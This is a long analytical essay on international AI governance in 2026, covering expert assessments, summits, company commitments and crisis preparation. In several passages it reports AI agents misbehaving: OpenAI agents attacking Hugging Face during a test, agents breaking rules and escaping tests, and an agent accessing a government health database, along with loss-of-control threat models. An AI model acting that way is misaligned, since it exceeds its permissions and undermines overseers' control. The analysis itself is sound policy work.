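Three international groups have tried to set down what scientists know. Bengio led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Singapore hosted a meeting in May that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by Casper, Mindermann, Oskar Galeev and others (2026). A new United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), released its preliminary report in July.

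| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A review of the science on general-purpose AI, at the request of countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit | A list of priorities for safety research, convened by Singapore | Yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside military uses |
| Authors | More than 100 experts under Bengio, with advisers nominated by governments | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries and a steering committee of 14 | 40 members, recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the General Assembly |
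| Disagreement | The writers describe conflicting views and have the final say | Contributors speak for themselves, and the text concentrates on shared priorities | Members need not endorse every point |
| Competitive pressure | Can lead developers to put speed ahead of managing risk | Rivals share an interest in safety research even while competing on capabilities | Common standards could prevent a race to the bottom among companies and countries |

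All three leave policy to governments, which makes it easier for rivals to take part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's page on it. On the most contentious subject, whether people will lose control of AI, the report says that some experts consider this implausible and others likely.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers for the report, but none of them could veto its contents. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line. This is slow and gives oil exporters a chance to soften the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it later. The AI report's writers can work faster and more freely, but governments can ignore the result more easily. Time reported in February that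 the United States, which had backed the previous edition, had declined to back this one.

The Singapore group has the most direct access to competing developers. Its listed contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, but nobody from Moonshot, DeepSeek, SpaceXAI or a US government agency. The first meeting, in April 2025, drew more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The organisers treat the resulting text as a "living document" (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025).

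Casper and colleagues argue that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what researchers learn, often does little or no harm to the parties' competitive positions. This is probably right about filters that keep child abuse images out of training data, for example. It is less clear for research that makes AI agents reliable. The Consensus presents unreliability as a leading obstacle to selling agents, so making them reliable would also make them more profitable and give developers another reason to hurry.

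The Singapore text also acknowledges that better methods are not enough. According to Casper and Mindermann, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Scientists can share methods across borders without much help from governments, but they can't supply those incentives.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set the rules for the UN panel. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. The Secretary-General chose his 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applications, according to CADE's *UN chief submits list of experts for new global AI scientific panel*. The Assembly then appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against (United Nations). Russia and China voted in favour.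 Two Americans serve on the panel, although an American diplomat called it "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", as reported in Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that it was "the minimum we all agree on" (United Nations). But the report's disclaimer describes only a broad consensus, and no member has to accept the report in full. Readers can't tell which findings all 40 members accept. The panel plans a full report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026) and could fix this by recording dissent on the most important points.

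In September the panel published a shorter brief on the Hugging Face attack. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusion that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a more serious loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring either.

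Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability. The panel did acknowledge that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned about how developers train agents. If OpenAI was simply careless, American courts and regulators could address the problem without China's help. If current training methods produce agents that knowingly break rules, Chinese developers who use the same methods have the same problem, so the two countries have more reason to work on it together.

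Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for being opaque. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. The Assembly's resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but it doesn't say that a conflict disqualifies anyone or that disclosures must be made public. It also invites companies and foundations to help pay for the panel's work. Publishing the disclosures would let readers judge the allegation.

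Bengio has made the panel's neutrality harder to defend. In July he said that recommending policies would politicise its work. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told the Security Council on 23 September that governments should license frontier AI. Members serve in a personal capacity, so he was free to say this, but a government that opposes licensing now has a reason to distrust the evidence he presents.

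He also chairs the first assessment, sits on the steering committee for the second and co-chairs the third. The UN members repeatedly cite the International AI Safety Report. Agreement among the three assessments would therefore be much less convincing than agreement among three separate groups, for the same reason that ten developers relying on one flawed test are less safe than they look.

### Why experts disagree

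Governments that ask scientists how dangerous AI is get very different answers. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, but between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Opinions may have changed since, but the more recent survey by Saeri and colleagues can't be used to measure the change because it sampled a different group, experts who had studied AI risk.

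Such disagreement can block a deal even between governments that trust each other. Suppose a government will slow down if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%, and its four advisers say 1%, 3%, 12% and 25%. It will slow down if it uses the average, which is just over 10%, but not if it uses the median, which is 7.5%. A panel that reported only what all four accept would put the chance at 1% or more, which wouldn't persuade the government to slow down. An official who has already decided to race can also quote only the 1% estimate.

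Some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity, which meetings can reduce. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts also tended to be the least familiar with AI safety.

Much of the disagreement about AI risk persists even after long discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise that paired people worried about AI with sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. After eight weeks, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved before 2030 and might change their minds, such as whether an independent evaluator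 would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. So they differed mainly over how soon the harm might come, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to slow AI development now.

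The UN members give a similar example from economics. They cite a large survey in which economists expected AI to raise American productivity growth by about 1.2% a year by 2030, or by close to 2% if AI improved rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained among respondents who assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they differed over how the job market would respond, so better measurements of AI would not have settled it. Reporting the source of a disagreement is more useful than reporting only that one exists.

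Experts and governments can also have different priorities even when they agree on the facts. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity as the top priority, while most other groups ranked safety first (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

### What a modest consensus is good for

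One objection to joint assessments is that people who disagree this much can sign only what nobody disputes. The UN panel's report, for example, mentions the race to the bottom in a single sentence of its chapter on security. That sentence attributes the race to competition between companies and countries but doesn't specify which ones are racing, how much risk this adds or which standards would stop it. Any government could agree with it without changing what it does. Ressa partly conceded the point when she said that 40 scientists from different contexts "build toward the center".

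Even so, a fact that everyone believes can become more useful when everyone knows that the others believe it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Suppose developers A and B have both privately concluded that nobody can reliably control advanced AI agents, and that this makes their race a stag hunt like the one in the first section. A developer that hasn't reached this conclusion still sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B has reached it, so A puts the chance that B will pace at 60% at most. In that stag hunt, pacing is the better choice for A only if this chance is more than two-thirds, so A races. B reasons the same way and races too, although both know about the danger and would rather slow down together.

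If both sides publicly endorse a report that describes the danger, neither has to wonder whether the other has noticed it, even though neither learns anything new about AI from the report. They could still race out of distrust, and in a true prisoner's dilemma they would race anyway.

Governments can also base requests on a fact they agree on. For instance, GCSP suggests that countries adopt a common deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious AI incidents, similar to a rule in New York. If Washington proposed this to Beijing before either had admitted that AI agents can break out of their tests, Beijing could dismiss it as an attempt to inspect Chinese companies. Once both have publicly accepted that fact, they can move on to debating what counts as an incident and who has to be told.

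Joint assessments can work only if the American and Chinese governments both accept the findings, and the United States voted against the UN panel and declined to back the International AI Safety Report. It did agree to an incident channel with China, so it apparently accepts that accidents can cross borders. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to civilian AI, so the panel can't help with military AI, where suspicion is greatest.

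## Summits, voluntary commitments and whether they are kept

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the first in a series of AI summits for heads of government, ministers and company executives. Unlike scientists, who can only advise, many of the people at these summits have the power to slow AI development down, but so far they have mostly signed statements.

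### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Signatories of the main statement | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed | Investment and adoption |
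| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Access and development |

A week before the first summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that it would not deliver a new international regulatory framework but could be an important first step. That was about right. The signatories warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and getting both American and Chinese officials to sign was an achievement. According to the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended both days, though the hosts did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms, so access was an issue from the start.

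On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should be able to test the most powerful new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that only one leading developer, Google DeepMind, had given Britain's new AI Safety Institute any pre-release access. At least two companies kept the promise about a year late. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

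In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, with thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The promise is unilateral, and the text makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Ministers from 27 countries also said they would work on shared risk thresholds, with the Paris summit as the next step.

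France called its meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI there. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Vance had warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A weaker text might have satisfied Vance, but it would have given Britain more to object to.

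India held the first summit in a developing country and focused on access to AI, skills and local languages. Companies made new voluntary commitments to publish more data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both are useful, but neither has much to do with a race between developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. When Narendra Modi had the executives on stage join hands for a photograph, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who were standing next to each other, did not. Seven months later, both were calling for developers to coordinate.

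The number of signatories grew as the subject moved away from safety, probably because it is easier to find 88 signatories for a statement about sharing the benefits of AI than for one about limiting it. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

### The initiatives of 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership of the current initiatives and probably the least power. The General Assembly created it in 2025 for all 193 member states to discuss AI, not to negotiate a treaty. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027.

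The other extreme was a closed lunch on 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, France. The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Amodei and Demis Hassabis addressed the leaders, and the executives proposed a US-led coalition to set standards and exclude China. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips. Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks impartially.

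The timing was bad because the Trump administration, citing national security, had forced Anthropic days earlier to cut off international access to its most powerful new models. An ally that joined the coalition to secure access would depend on the government that had just taken it away, and European officials were already worried about an American "kill switch". A coalition without China would also leave the race between the United States and China unchanged. Amodei's September plan was broader because it also included authoritarian governments.

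Middle-sized countries then issued their own call for action. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland, with 18 other countries and the European Commission, published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A 21st country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

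This is the most relevant proposal for pacing that any large group of governments has made. If an institution called states together when a model crossed a threshold, they could agree on a pause before models reached the next threshold. But the United States and China, which hold most of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, have not signed the statement, though it is still open for endorsement. Those who signed agreed only to "explore" the institution and are not committed to building it.

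The UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September. That day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the head of Hugging Face all spoke at the meeting. France's foreign minister, who chaired it, came close to endorsing pacing, saying that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026).

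Kratsios answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative wanted each state to choose its own controls. China's ambassador called for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and safety.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them. A general limit on AI progress therefore has no chance there at present, but a narrower rule might pass. In 2004 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Amodei repeated his proposal for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A resolution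 on that subject would resemble Resolution 1540, though the September meeting was only a briefing.

Macron tried again on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies and governments signed together. Six countries and ten companies signed at first (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone in its list from the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China were not among the original signatories, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the discussion.

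The developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This improves on earlier promises, which mostly covered released products, and it applies to the kind of test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Call is weaker on independent evaluation, which developers will support only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without changing anything it does. It is also weaker on shared risk limits, because it contains none, two and a half years after ministers in Seoul said they would work on them.

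### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, for 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

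Burnham announced the plan on 30 November, after Britain's AI Security Institute warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has probably been a more important result of the Bletchley summit than the declaration, because it was able to brief a prime minister three years later.

The four guardrails are aims, and no text exists yet for anyone to sign. The institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham is aiming for agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027 but acknowledges that the world cannot wait until then to act. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, they will be eight to ten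 times as long by the time of that summit.

Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The G20's most recent agreement on technology shows what the United States is willing to sign. In September, under an American presidency, all the members endorsed the "Carolina principles", which aim to speed up innovation and recommend using existing rules for each industry where appropriate, with new regulation only for novel problems (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)). Burnham can argue that AI that improves itself is a novel problem, but the US government has just told the Security Council that it does not want global governance.

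Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government may fear that strict rules would drive developers elsewhere. If so, regulators face a coordination failure much like that of the companies. Each country that waits makes it easier for the others to wait. Britain has more leverage than most countries because Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could bind at least part of a frontier developer whatever happens at the G20.

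### Did the companies keep their promises?

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, let outsiders report flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do.

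*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments by checking what they had published against specific criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero in that area, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

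A company with a low score may have kept its promise without publishing anything about the work. This is quite likely for security, since describing defences in detail helps attackers. But promises like these are supposed to reassure rivals as well as the public, and they can't do that if companies keep them in secret.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the companies promised to publish frontier safety policies by February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a policy, according to METR. xAI released a draft at the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories and was not among the 12. It makes GLM-5.2, an open model with few safeguards.

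Publishing a framework is also easier than writing a thorough one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, about one and a half times the highest actual score.

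Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or said what level of capability would make them pause development. The second omission is more serious, because a promise to stop at a threshold means little if nobody has said where the threshold is. Still, SaferAI's criteria go well beyond the Seoul text, so a score of 20% does not mean that a company kept a fifth of its promise. The researchers also graded the companies' written policies, not whether the companies followed them.

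The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a panel of outside experts to grade a wider range of behaviour. In the December 2025 edition, the highest overall grade among the eight companies was a C+, and none scored above a D on preparing for existential risks. The institute campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so it is not a neutral grader, but its conclusion resembles SaferAI's.

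Vague wording also makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a commitment. In March 2025 Google released a first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling it experimental, and did not publish a safety document for the model until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. Whether Google broke a commitment depends on whether an experimental model that anyone can use counts as released, and no one was responsible for deciding that.

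The promise to stop has weakened since the Seoul summit, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have safety policies that depend partly on what rivals do. Companies set their own thresholds and may revise them, so the strictest of the Seoul commitments restrains a company only as long as it wants to be restrained.

Voluntary commitments have done more good as models for legislation. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union could require safety frameworks more easily because several companies had already published them. A promise that no company has carried out, such as naming the capability at which it would pause, seems harder to turn into law in the same way.

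Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House accord at the end of September. They and Microsoft signed the Paris Call in November and then the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Google and Nvidia also signed the principles. Anthropic and OpenAI thus made three sets of promises in about ten weeks. The sets overlap, and no single body tracks compliance with all of them.

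### Why summits rarely bind anyone

Most summits work by consensus, so the least willing participant determines how strict the text can be. Suppose five states would accept limits on AI up to strictness 9, 8, 6, 3 and 1 on a ten-point scale. A text that all five sign can be no stricter than 1. If the two least willing states leave, the other three can agree on 6. Leaving them out matters little if they have no AI industry, but in practice they are likely to be the ones with the chips. The September statement by 21 countries included only willing states, whereas nearly everybody agreed to the New Delhi declaration.

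Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, describe the two ways international coordination on AI can go wrong as fragmentation and hollowness. Rival groups led by the G7 and China could adopt incompatible standards, or new global bodies could lack substance.

The summits also have no permanent staff to follow up on promises, and the host chooses the agenda. Ministers in Seoul left further work on shared thresholds to the Paris summit, where the hosts were more interested in investment. The G20 has moved in the opposite direction, from an American presidency that promoted innovation to a British one that wants to discuss control. A developer or government that dislikes one year's agenda can wait for the next host.

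*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 research paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, argues that the strongest states have the least reason to accept limits. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, so Wilkinson and colleagues see no incentive for it to do so by treaty. They write that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

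The point about China is strong, though some of the verification methods in development would check compliance without revealing the weights. The point about the United States overlooks that a treaty could slow Chinese companies, which an American law cannot do. The United States could have cut its own arsenal at any time, but it signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union to limit the Soviet arsenal too. It has a similar incentive to sign an AI treaty unless it expects to win the race, doubts the danger or thinks China would cheat.

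Poorer countries have a different objection. Few are close to building a frontier model, and Chatham House finds that many care more about getting chips, data and computing power than about writing rules. A limit on frontier AI can look to them like a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves. Nuclear negotiators addressed a similar suspicion in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

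An AI agreement could offer countries access to models and computing power in return for accepting safety rules. The September statement hints at such an exchange, since it calls for stronger oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI. Kenya and South Africa both signed it. The offer would cost rich countries money, and they would have to provide the access they promised. Some non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

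### The case for preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits will not solve these problems. They expect rapid progress only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore, probably after a crisis. The crisis might start with AI failures that freeze financial markets, an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target, or a model that escapes human control. In a crisis, leaders have to decide quickly, opponents of action lose some power to block it, and coordination starts to look like a solution instead of a burden.

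The paper's best historical example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. They could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects. The paper also cites the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter international rules on bank capital, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, after which governments strengthened their cyber authorities.

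Even after Chernobyl, countries did not adopt a broader convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. The COVID-19 pandemic, which the researchers treat as a cautionary tale, killed millions of people, yet governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and did so without the United States.

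A good agreement does not always need a disaster first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. This one exception does not refute the researchers, who say only that governance regimes rarely emerge from foresight alone. But they chose cases in which a crisis had already happened. To learn how often crises produce good rules, they would also have to count near misses and disasters that changed nothing, as well as agreements reached before any crisis.

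A crisis could also make the race worse. If an AI agent shut down an American power grid and Washington blamed Beijing, Congress might fund faster development. The researchers mention misattribution as something to prepare for, and they don't claim that crises are desirable or reliably lead to good governance. The first real loss of control could also be so severe that nobody gets to write rules afterwards, in which case only an agreement made before the crisis would be useful.

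The researchers therefore want governments to prepare. Some of what they recommend has begun to happen.

| Advice from March 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Draft treaties in advance, with red lines for unacceptable risks | Independent experts have drafted both, but the major powers have adopted neither |
| Give AI security institutes formal powers in a crisis | Britain has put more money into AI testing and cyber defence, but only offers its institute's help to companies |
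| Prepare ways to shut down dangerous models | Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to have them |
| Build back channels between rival countries | The United States and China agreed to an incident channel, but by mid-November had not said who would staff it |
| Share information between companies and governments | Signatories of the Paris Call promised incident reporting and agreed to explore a further mechanism |

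### Was the summer of 2026 such a crisis?

Governments have now had five months since the Hugging Face attack in early July 2026, as long as they had after Chernobyl. They have produced several statements, a channel for reporting incidents and a plan for a compact, but no new binding agreement.

The attack may have been too small to prompt a strong response. Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout across Europe and forced the Soviet Union to evacuate more than 100,000 people. OpenAI's agents did little damage, and most people who heard about the attack could carry on as before. The paper's argument is about events too harmful to ignore, so a weak response to a near miss is only weak evidence against it.

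The attack did change what leaders talked about. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Britain, which refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, is now asking the G20 for an agreement. It is hard to know how much of this the attack caused. Amodei's essay, the resignation of Jacob Coxon and the speed of AI progress also pushed leaders in this direction, and Burnham was dealing with an attack on his own pensions ministry that he thinks AI assisted.

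The American government changed its position less. It agreed to the channel with China and hosted the companies' accord, but Kratsios told the Security Council in September much the same thing he had said in New Delhi in February. The crisis barely weakened the American veto, the most important one, though crises are supposed to weaken the vetoes of the strongest states.

The summer's events better support the paper's other claim, that responses work best when the institutions already exist. The UN had appointed its scientific panel in February, so the panel could publish an analysis of the attack by September. Britain's institute could advise the prime minister because an earlier government had set it up three years before. The toughest response may come from the European Commission, which reportedly plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its power to fine them comes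 from a law the EU adopted in 2024, before any known attack on a company by a swarm of agents.
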